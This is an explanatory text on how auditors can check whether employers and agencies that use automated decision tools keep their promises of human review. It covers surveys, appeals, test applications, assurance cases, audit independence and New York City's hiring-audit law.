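Suppose the criterion is that 80 per cent of rejected applicants say they understood the reason they were given. The auditor writes to 1,000 of them, 250 reply, and 210 of those, or 84 per cent, say yes. That is above the criterion, but the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 21 to 96 per cent, because 750 did not reply. The auditor could telephone a random 100 of the 750. If 80 answer and 60 of them say they understood, the combined estimate falls to about 77 per cent, and the employer narrowly fails. The 20 who didn't answer the telephone might be different again. Some people will also say they understood a reason when they didn't, so it would help to ask them to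 repeat it in their own words.

### Complaints as leads

If one applicant complains and produces a rejection email that gives no reason, claim 4 is false as written. But a dozen complaints from 10,000 applicants are weak evidence of how often something goes wrong, because most people annoyed by a rejection will apply elsewhere instead of complaining.

Complaints are more useful as leads. Suppose the auditor discovers that the applicant who was given no reason had applied by phone, and that the phone version of the form never stored the manager's comments. The auditor might then search the log and find 400 other people with the same problem, none of whom complained. The auditor should also look for complaints outside the employer's own file, such as those made to a regulator or a trade union, because an employer that classifies complaints itself can record "nobody read my answers" as "unhappy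 with outcome".

People can't complain about an automated decision if they don't know it was automated. Most of Revealing Reality's participants did not believe that employers used fully automated hiring in practice, although 16 of the 37 employers the ICO looked at probably did. An employer that receives no complaints about automation may therefore have treated everyone well, or it may not have told anyone that it was using automation.

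The obvious remedy is better notice. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the regulator has asked employers to provide it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that the 16 employers have committed to acting on its recommendations, but somebody will need to check that they do.

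A notice about an AI tool works only if people read it. A recruiter told Revealing Reality that few candidates read the privacy policy on careers sites. The employer should repeat the notice in the rejection email, when people have a reason to care. A week later, the auditor could ask a random 100 recipients how the employer had assessed their answers. If only 30 mention a tool, the notice has failed for most of them. The auditor could then tell the other 70 that the employer used one and ask whether they would have objected. This would give a rough estimate of how many people would have complained had they known, but it would probably be too high, because objecting in a survey is easier than writing a complaint.

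### Appeals and the errors they leave out

A successful appeal is stronger evidence than a complaint, because someone has re-examined the decision and changed it. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to help assess claims and refuses 5,000 people in a year. If 50 of them appeal and 40 win, the agency has proof of 40 errors.

Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 people, 50 appeal and 40 win. An auditor would know much less about the other 4,950 refusals than about those 50. The agency might claim an error rate of 0.8 per cent by counting only the 40 successful appeals, which assumes that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly refused. A critic might apply the 80 per cent success rate to all 5,000 refusals and allege 4,000 errors, which assumes that the people who didn't appeal had equally strong cases. Neither assumption is safe, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but illness,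 poor English or fear of officials may stop them.

To estimate the missing errors, the agency can review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed:

1. It draws 200 of the 4,950 files at random.
2. Experienced officers decide each claim again in a blind review.
3. They find that 10 of the 200 refusals, or 5 per cent, were wrong.
4. Applied to all 4,950, that rate implies about 248 errors. The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent, or roughly 136 to 443 errors.
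5. With the 40 errors from appeals, the estimated total is 288, or 5.8 per cent of all refusals.

On this estimate, appeals corrected about one error in seven. The agency should also pay the 10 people it has just found and look for others whose files have the same fault.

The estimate depends on how well the officers review the files. The agency could mix in 10 refusals that appeals had already overturned and see how many the officers catch. If they catch only six, they are probably missing errors in the main sample too, and the true rate may be nearer 8 per cent than 5. Ten files are too few to correct the estimate precisely, but that result would be reason enough not to treat the officers' answers as the truth.

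Appeals and file reviews can also give different results because claimants add new evidence when they appeal. If a claimant wins by sending a hospital letter the agency had never seen, the first decision may have been reasonable given what was on file. Similar letters may be missing from many of the 200 sampled files, and a second officer can't discover that by reading them. The agency could invite the sampled claimants to add anything it had missed. This would find more errors but take longer, and people who were too ill to appeal may not reply either.

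The appeal success rate is easy to misread. Suppose the agency moves the appeal instructions from the last page of the refusal letter to the first for a random half of the people it refuses. Of the 2,500 who get the old letter, 25 appeal and 20 win. Of the 2,500 who get the new one, 100 appeal and 50 win. The success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, although the new letter has led the agency to correct 30 more errors. A very low success rate could mean that the first decisions were sound or that the appeal officers uphold them automatically.

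Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, provide some evidence that people affected by a system would want to be able to appeal its decisions even if it were accurate. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers randomly varied who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered.

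| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cut wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Involve a human in the decision | 27.2 |
| Offer human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Let applicants choose a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Give a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Have an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that people valued appeals about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30 per cent. If appeals mattered only for correcting errors, people should have valued them more as errors rose, so applicants may value the chance to be heard partly for its own sake. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not say how often the human review succeeded, and even the best system still made errors. The participants were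 also choosing from descriptions rather than reporting how an employer had treated them. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that better accuracy makes up for removing appeals.

### Posing as an applicant

Appeal files cover only people who managed to appeal. To find out what stops the others, an auditor can pose as an applicant or customer and record whether they can reach a person with authority over the decision.

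At our employer, the auditor could submit 40 fictional applications that are weak enough for the employer to reject. Each tester then disputes the rejection using only the information in the email. Some should ring and others write, at different times of day, and a few should avoid official terms. A real applicant is more likely to write "I think there's been a mistake" than to request human intervention. The testers note each step, and the auditor later checks in the employer's system whether the person they reached could change the result. The invented results might look like this:

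| Stage | Testers who got this far, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Found a way to dispute the rejection | 34 |
| Received a reply within 20 working days | 28 |
| Dealt with a person who had read the application | 19 |
| Dealt with someone able to change the result | 8 |

The employer could truthfully report that it answered 28 of the 34 requests on time, or 82 per cent. But only 8 of the 40 testers, or 20 per cent, reached a person who could help them. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 35 per cent, but it is clearly incompatible with a promise to everyone. Even if all 40 testers had succeeded, the auditor could not have ruled out a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

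The stages also show the employer what to fix. The six testers who found no way to dispute the rejection needed a clearer email. Another 11 reached a well-informed person who lacked authority, so the employer needed to change that person's permissions.

Test contacts probably give too favourable a picture. Testers are paid to persist and have usually read the rules, while a real applicant may give up after ten minutes on hold. Staff may also recognise a fictional applicant and take more care. The auditor can reduce the first problem by recruiting job seekers as testers and letting them stop whenever they normally would. The auditor can check for the second by comparing response times for test contacts with those for real requests in the log.

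To test whether a manager with the authority to reverse a rejection would use it, the auditor should include a few strong applications that the tool is known to score wrongly. A manager who reviews them properly ought to reverse the rejection. The employer must withdraw these applications before it compares finalists, as it must with planted test files.

Because the method involves deception, a senior person at the employer should approve it. As with planted files, the employer should warn staff that tests happen and discipline nobody over the results. Fictional applications are unsuitable for some decisions, because a false claim for benefits or credit could break the law and a fictional patient could take an appointment from a real one. For these decisions, the auditor can ask real claimants or customers who already want to dispute a decision to keep a diary of their attempts. Their cases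 will be less uniform than fictional ones, and they will know that an auditor is interested, but the agency's staff won't be able to tell them from anyone else.

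## From separate findings to a verdict on the organisation

After following our employer for a year, an auditor will have a log, an override rate, a test result, a survey and notes from 40 trial complaints. Each describes part of one hiring process. The promise on the careers page applies to the whole organisation, so the auditor still has to work out whether anything is missing and how the findings combine.

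### Finding every system that affects a decision

The employer told the auditor about the tool that scores written answers. But it may also use AI to choose who sees the job advert, and its video-interview software may rank the applicants managers have advanced. If the auditor examines only the scoring tool, the report could be accurate and still mislead an applicant rejected by a manager because of the video ranking.

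Even a public body with a legal duty to list its AI systems can get the list wrong. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the AI inventory of the IRS, the US tax agency. The inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, but the omissions were more serious. The IRS had left out contracted tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. It had also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI.

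One inventory entry can also hide several uses. The IRS first developed one system to select tax returns to audit for research. Two other units later used it to choose returns to audit for non-compliance, and the IRS listed all three uses in a single entry. IRS officials defended this by saying the uses had similar goals. GAO wanted separate entries, which seems right, since each unit deals with different taxpayers and may review the output differently.

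Problems like the IRS's are common. An earlier GAO review of data from fiscal year 2022 found incomplete or inaccurate inventories at 15 of 20 agencies. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

GAO suggests searching contracts for keywords. IRS procurement officials replied that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI, although one official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible. An auditor can also start from the decisions. At our employer, the auditor could pick 50 applicants at random, follow each from the application form to the final email, and list every piece of software that affected the outcome. This sample would miss a tool that affects 5 per cent of applicants about 8 per cent of the time, and one that affects 1 per cent about 60 per cent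 of the time. The sample also can't include people who never applied because software didn't show them the advert.

### Counting systems or counting decisions

Suppose an insurer uses 20 AI systems in 100,000 decisions about people each year. Its staff properly review the output of 19 systems, which account for 40,000 of those decisions. The twentieth system makes the other 60,000, all on motor claims, and nobody meaningfully reviews them. The insurer can truthfully report that 95 per cent of its systems comply, even though only 40 per cent of its decisions do. If it had left the motor claims system out of its inventory, it would have reported 100 per cent on both measures.

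If the insurer promised that people stay in charge of every decision, the auditor should count decisions. Even 40 per cent may overstate how well the insurer kept its promise, because most of the decisions may be approvals that nobody would dispute. Suppose the motor claims system refused 12,000 claims and staff using the other 19 systems refused 3,000 requests. Then only 20 per cent of the refusals had a proper review. The auditor could also give more weight to a refused life insurance policy than to a refused windscreen claim, but there is no agreed figure for how much more.

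### Averages, minimums and violations

The auditor also has to choose a rule for turning results into a verdict. The rule could be an average across everyone, a minimum that every group must reach, or a short list of violations, any of which rules out a favourable verdict. The table applies all three rules to invented employers that each rejected 8,000 applicants and promised every one of them a true, individual reason. The violations in this example are leaving a whole group without a safeguard and attaching a demeaning label to an applicant.

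| What went wrong | Average: rejected applicants given a true reason | Minimum: at least 80% in every group | No listed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 400 phone applicants got a reason | 95% | Fail | Fail |
| 560 clerical mistakes, spread evenly | 93% | Pass | Pass |
| 80 clerical mistakes, and a dashboard label of "probably depressed" | 99% | Pass | Fail |

The employer with scattered mistakes has the lowest average, yet it is the only one that passes both of the other tests. Like a single dignity score, an average is a poor measure of dignity, because treating the 7,600 online applicants well can't make up for giving no reason to the 400 who applied by phone. The auditor should still publish the numbers alongside the verdict, because the scattered mistakes affected 560 people, more than the phone problem did, and each of them is owed a reason.

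A minimum for every group would catch the phone problem if the auditor thought of phone applicants as a group, but few auditors would until somebody complained. Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose the auditor samples 20 people from each of ten groups, and the employer treats 90 per cent of every group properly. Each sample has about a 4 per cent chance of falling below 80 per cent, so the employer has about a 36 per cent chance of failing in at least one group.

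The EU applies a strict version of the third rule to the largest online platforms, which must pay for yearly audits under its Digital Services Act (DSA). These audits cover legal duties and voluntary commitments under codes of conduct. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to reach a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on those duties negative.

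In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG, which carries out some of the audits, counted 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services in the second round, published in late 2025. Yet only 6 per cent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a third round of reports that has since appeared.

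Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects to this "binary standard". The auditor, EY, found that Google's five services complied with 331 of 352 obligations (94 per cent), but gave all five a negative opinion. One negative finding concerned a missing summary of a single Google Shopping policy. A more substantial one was that YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all 24 official EU languages.

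Google has a point about the arithmetic. Each service had about 70 obligations. If each obligation had an independent 1 per cent chance of a negative finding, a service would have about a 51 per cent chance of failing overall. With a list of only five violations, that chance would be about 5 per cent. The list of violations that rule out a favourable verdict should therefore be short and contain only serious wrongs, or readers will learn to ignore the verdict.

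The auditor also has to separate accidents from violations. Our employer might count a failure as a violation if it results from the way the process works, or if the employer knew about it and didn't fix it. The email failure that left 40 people without notice would not count, but the phone form that never stored managers' comments would. Employers will be tempted to call every failure an accident, so they should have to show that it was one.

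An auditor could not reach a verdict from a percentage tolerance alone. EY generally treated an error rate above 5 per cent as material. The 400 phone applicants are exactly 5 per cent of the 8,000, so the employer would narrowly pass on that measure. EY's threshold also covers other material "qualitative" variance, and an auditor of dignity would often need to rely on that provision.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support a verdict. The European Commission requires an auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance to explain why. If our employer had deleted half its log, the auditor should report "no conclusion" for claim 1, and the employer shouldn't be able to count that as a pass.

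### Building an assurance case

None of these rules explains why the findings support the verdict. Engineers in fields such as aviation and energy use an assurance case for this. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for AI systems, defines it as a structured argument that assures another party that the available evidence warrants a claim. It needs a goal, claims that put the goal into practice, and evidence for those claims. The claims usually form a hierarchy, in which evidence supports the lower claims, which in turn support the top one, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains. Whoever writes the case should also record their doubts, which specialists call "defeaters". Managing them is an active research topic, as *Defeater Cards* (2026) illustrates.

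In the year described so far, a case for our employer would fail because managers left 7,200 sets of answers unopened. Suppose that the following year the employer gives managers enough time, and they open every file. The case's top claim is that "a person made every decision on an application that the tool had scored".

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other AI system affects these decisions | The auditor followed 50 applications from start to finish | A rarely used tool could escape the sample | Supported |
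| Managers had the answers on screen before deciding | A log of 10,000 decisions, checked with trial applications | Managers may open a file and not read it | Supported |
| Managers could override any score without penalty | Software permissions, job descriptions and staff ratings | Line managers may discourage overrides in conversation | Supported |
| Managers corrected at least 80% of the tool's errors in a test | They corrected 75 of 100 planted errors | They may take more care with files they think are planted | False |

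These claims support the top claim because a decision belongs to the manager, not the tool, if the manager has seen the answers, is free to depart from the score, and usually does so when the score is wrong. One of the supporting claims is false, so the employer has not made its case. The employer could reply that managers who correct 75 per cent of errors are plainly making decisions. That is a reasonable objection to the 80 per cent threshold, and the case shows clearly that the dispute is about the threshold, not the evidence. But the employer chose the threshold itself and should not lower it after seeing the result.

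For each doubt, the auditor can look for more evidence, accept the doubt openly, or decide that it defeats the claim. Anonymous interviews with managers might settle whether anyone discourages overrides. The auditor has to rely mostly on the known-answer test to judge whether managers read what they opened. The employer would normally write the case, and it has an interest in listing mild doubts. A trade union or a group of rejected applicants should be able to add more serious ones, though the list will still miss any problem that nobody has thought of.

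Auditors can easily overestimate how much several pieces of evidence prove together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and similar systems, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether a common cause could make all of it fail. At our employer, the record of opened files, the review times and the first views that managers wrote down all come from one log. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they were independent, the chance that all three were misleading would be 0.1 per cent. But if a fault in the log's clock would spoil all three, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Trial complaints don't depend on the clock, so they add more than a fourth figure from the log would.

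The same paper recommends stating which changes would require reassessing the case. For our employer, these might include a new version of the tool or twice as many applications.

*DEMM-Bench* (2026) points out that assurance cases deal with the properties of a system, whereas its own method checks whether there is enough evidence about particular decisions. Our employer could therefore have a sound assurance case and still be unable to tell applicant 4817 whether anyone properly considered her answers.

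### Whether a "human oversight score" measures oversight

A board may find an assurance case too long and ask for a number instead. A deployer could easily produce one. The certification scheme in *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) has 62 objectives for human oversight, and the deployer could report the percentage it meets. But *AI Assessment in Practice* warns that many frameworks lack widely accepted methods for aggregating AI risks.

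Suppose our employer averages four figures for its original year. All its managers have completed the training, all their job descriptions let them override the tool, and all the decisions in the log have a named reviewer, so it gives itself 100 for each. Managers opened 28 per cent of the files, so the fourth figure is 28. The average is 82 out of 100.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains how to examine such a number. Oversight, like a teacher's effectiveness, is a construct, meaning something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. They cite a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Our employer's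 score would probably be very reliable, because job descriptions rarely change, but it could still be consistently wrong.

They then divide construct validity into seven aspects. The employer's score does badly on one of them, face validity, which is whether the result looks plausible. Few people who knew about the 7,200 unopened files would give the employer a score of 82.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. The employer's score doesn't specify which purpose of oversight it covers, and it omits time and independence. It is also wrong to average the components, because this lets good training compensate for unopened files, and training is of no use to a manager who never opens a file. Multiplying the four figures as proportions would give a score of 28, which is closer to the truth. But multiplication would also give a deployer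 that scored 90 per cent on each of ten components an overall score of only 35.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures that researchers have validated. The employer could compare its departments' scores with the departments' results on planted errors. Comparing the scores with another score based on the same training files would prove little. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about a US tool that predicts reoffending partly from arrest records. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, even if arrests are a poor guide to crime.

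Discriminant validity requires that a measure not track something other than what it is meant to measure. The employer's score may instead reflect how much the employer spends on paperwork, since a large personnel department can perfect three of the four figures without affecting any decision.

To have predictive validity, the score should predict something measured separately, such as how many wrong rejections a blind review finds. To have hypothesis validity, it should support sensible beliefs about oversight, such as that oversight gets worse when managers are overworked. But three of the four figures would stay at 100 even if the workload tripled.

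The last aspect, consequential validity, is about the effects of using the measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that when US school districts used test-based scores to decide funding and teachers' jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers began to "teach to the test".

They regard validity as a matter of degree, so the employer can keep its score and might use it to notice that one office has stopped training people. But an auditor shouldn't base the verdict on the score.

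### What happens when reviewers have a target

The schools' response is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy.

Suppose our employer worries that its managers are rubber-stamping the tool's recommendations, and orders them to override 5 per cent. They currently override 200 of 7,000, so they would need another 150. A busy manager could advance a red applicant in the morning and reject the same person in the afternoon. The log would record an override, but the applicant would still be rejected and would have been given false hope for a few hours.

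Random overrides would be worse. Suppose the tool was wrong in 700 cases, and the original 200 overrides corrected 100 errors and created 100 new ones, so 700 decisions were still wrong. If managers choose the extra 150 overrides at random from the recommendations they had accepted, they will correct about 13 errors and create about 137. The override rate will rise from 2.9 to 5 per cent, and the number of wrong decisions will rise from 700 to about 824.

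The obvious remedy is to replace the target for overrides with one for correcting planted errors, and to limit false alarms so that managers can't meet the target by overriding everything. Managers could still learn to recognise planted files, or get better at catching only the kinds of error in the test.

An auditor can also have an expert judge a random sample of overrides. This would expose most of the pointless ones, though it costs more than counting them.

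Keeping the sample secret also makes gaming harder. The EU's platform rules require auditors to choose samples without interference from the company. At our employer, the auditor could wait until January to decide which weeks of the previous year to examine. But auditors can't keep the criteria secret, because applicants need them to understand the verdict. Changing the measures every year would also make gaming harder, but nobody could then tell whether the employer had improved.

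Finally, the employer can avoid using these figures to set managers' pay and ratings. This removes much of the managers' reason to cheat, but the employer still wants a favourable verdict. It might steer the planted files towards its most careful managers, so the auditor should control who receives them.

### Accepting a policy as proof

A deployer can get a favourable verdict without manipulating any numbers if the auditor accepts the existence of a policy as proof that people follow it. The best evidence of how easily this happens comes from American courts. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers created antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated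 the mere presence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Sociologists call structures "symbolic" when they signal compliance without necessarily changing conduct.

In one case, a company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, but the employee who sued was accusing that supervisor. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

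Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to examine who won. They estimated that an employee's chance of at least a partial victory would fall from 43 per cent to about 20 per cent if the judge relied on one such structure without examining it, and to about 19 per cent if the judge examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had found adequate.

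This is an association, and some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. It was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when the person suing had little influence and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's intentions. Both conditions apply to a hiring audit, because rejected applicants have almost no influence over the auditor and nobody can see whether a manager considered an application. However, judges are not auditors, and these cases are decades old.

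An auditor can guard against this by accepting a policy as evidence only for claims about design. For claims about practice, the employer should have to show cases in which the safeguard changed something, such as a complaint that led it to repair the phone form. This test also has limits, because an employer with one good case can keep citing it every year. The auditor's own examination of a safeguard may also be only for show. Krieger and colleagues found that some judges declared a procedure adequate even though the facts they recited showed it wasn't.

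*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might work. Krieger and colleagues offer part of an answer from earlier research on the promotion of women and minorities. Plans that set concrete goals, and held the employer accountable for them, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while common measures such as diversity training did little. That is a good reason to put numbers in claims, like the 80 per cent in claim 3. But a number also gives the employer a target to game, so the auditor has to check how managers reached the figure each time.

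## Independent auditors and what their audits have found

Many auditors have a financial tie to the employer they audit, unlike the judges who accepted a policy as proof of practice. So far, we have assumed that our employer's auditor has access to the log, the software and the staff, and no reason to please anyone. Real auditors seldom have both that access and that independence.

### Who pays and who reads the report

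An internal audit team works for the organisation it examines. In a customer audit, an organisation examines its supplier, as a hospital might examine the agency that screens its job applicants. An independent auditor is part of neither the customer nor the supplier, although the organisation it audits usually pays the fee.

| Type of audit | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who reads the result |
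|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation | The organisation | Nearly everything it holds | Its board and managers |
| Customer | The customer | The customer | What the contract allows | The customer |
| Independent, hired by the organisation | The organisation | The organisation | What the organisation and the tool's provider agree to show | The organisation, and the public if it agrees or the law requires it |
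| Independent, with no contract | The auditor or a funder | The auditor | What an outsider can find or test | Usually the public |

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), reserve the term "third-party audit" for the last row. Their example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a US tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had no contract with the tool's maker. Others apply the term to any outside firm, so a reader who sees it on a careers page still needs to find out who paid for the audit.

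Pymetrics, which provides hiring tools, paid academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then marketed the result as a third-party audit. Researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another provider of hiring tools, hired an outside firm that read its documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making readers accept a confidentiality agreement before they could see the report. The Pymetrics audit was less independent than its marketing suggested, but its method was public, so outsiders could check it for mistakes.

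Payment from clients can influence even an honest auditor. Suppose a firm has ten clients who each pay £30,000 a year. The firm loses a tenth of its income if a strict verdict makes one of them leave, but loses nothing if it gives a lenient verdict that nobody checks.

Access to data can be as big a problem for auditors as money. Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 people who worked with New York City's hiring audits. The law required employers to get an audit, but the hiring tools' providers often held the data and had no duty to hand it over. Confidentiality agreements blocked some auditors, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a provider. Our employer could avoid this by writing the auditor's access into the contract before it buys the tool, while the provider still wants the sale.

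The auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise the companies they audited. One said that working closely with clients on their data allowed a better audit. That is plausible, but an auditor who helps an employer design its review process will later judge their own work. US law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. In New York, some employers even did the audit in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent.

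### What a certificate covers

Applicants are more likely to see a certificate than an audit report. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from advising a client on its system and then certifying it. Certifiers must also audit the client in two stages before issuing a certificate, return at least once a year, and carry out a renewal audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on the audit team's knowledge of AI and the time the audit needs, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

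These rules should keep out some incompetent certifiers, but a certificate still isn't evidence about individual decisions. The certifier compares what the organisation does with the standard and with the organisation's own procedures. If our employer's procedure requires managers to open every file, a certifier who takes a random sample of ten will almost certainly find a breach, because managers left 72 per cent of files unopened. If the procedure only requires them to "review the dashboard", the same ten files may comply. The employer also proposes what the certificate will cover, so it could seek certification for its customer-service chatbot but not for recruitment, and still mention the certificate on its careers page.

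Two other schemes use more specific criteria. The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which assesses particular AI systems for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and also certifies the assessors. ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, has volunteers write detailed audit criteria and trains auditors to apply them. It wants each criterion to have a yes-or-no answer, and wants auditors kept separate from advisers. Such criteria make it easier for two auditors to agree, but one such as "the employer has a procedure for human review" can be met even if nobody follows the procedure. Like the EU's conformity mark, a certificate for the scoring tool would not cover what managers do with the scores.

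A certificate can also be wrong about what it covers. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions, including health and safety. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, after a local subcontractor inspected it. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire in an extortion plot, but that doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

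An inspector can see a locked fire exit far more easily than a manager's lack of attention. The inspector could still miss the locked exit if the factory has prepared for the visit, which is a good reason to arrive unannounced.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

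The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median. A group's "impact ratio" is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The 80 per cent rule of thumb for comparing men's and women's interview rates corresponds to a ratio of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. It may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

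None of this tests whether people are in charge of decisions. Our employer's tool could have an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group even if managers rejected 5,700 applicants without reading their applications. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who conduct these audits, argues that mathematical tests alone cannot capture the effects of bias, and adds criteria for governance and risk assessment that the law doesn't require. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules also leave auditors, or a future standards body, to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

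### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, such as a manager's judgement.

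All three depend on how an employer uses the tool, so two employers could buy identical software and truthfully reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Civil society groups warned the city that employers would declare themselves exempt and asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test. Companies in the industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

Our employer's 5,700 unread rejections meet the first condition. But like most of the employers the ICO contacted, it believes its managers make the decisions, as it promised they would. It would therefore probably conclude that the law doesn't apply and hire no auditor.

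Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tried to find out how many employers obeyed the law. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which no audit was found might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have hidden the report on its website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a visible audit is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came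 mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

Several auditors told the researchers about clients whose tools were covered by the law but who paid for an audit and then declined to publish the results. Some employers had a financial reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more. Published audits may therefore be more favourable than unpublished ones.

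The city could reduce this problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short annual statement that lists its hiring tools and explains why any are exempt. Employers would still judge their own tools, but an inspector could pick 50 statements at random and ask to see the dashboard and the log.

### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies had published one. Some employers replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

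The law allows auditors to use "test data" if the employer has too few real applicants for meaningful statistics, and 16 per cent of reports used it. Some auditors produced this data with a random number generator. If random numbers replace the tool's scores, every group will have about the same average score and the impact ratios will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. One audit based entirely on test data showed its results on a dashboard with all green lights.

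Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of possible results for one group by assuming that all the missing applicants belong to it:

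lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applied + missing)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 95 out of 150, or 63 per cent. Dividing these rates by the men's 50 per cent gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1.27, so there could be a serious disparity despite the published ratio of 0.9.

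When the researchers did this for the real audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants whose race or sex was unknown instead had a similar mix of race and sex to the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often the tool selected those applicants.

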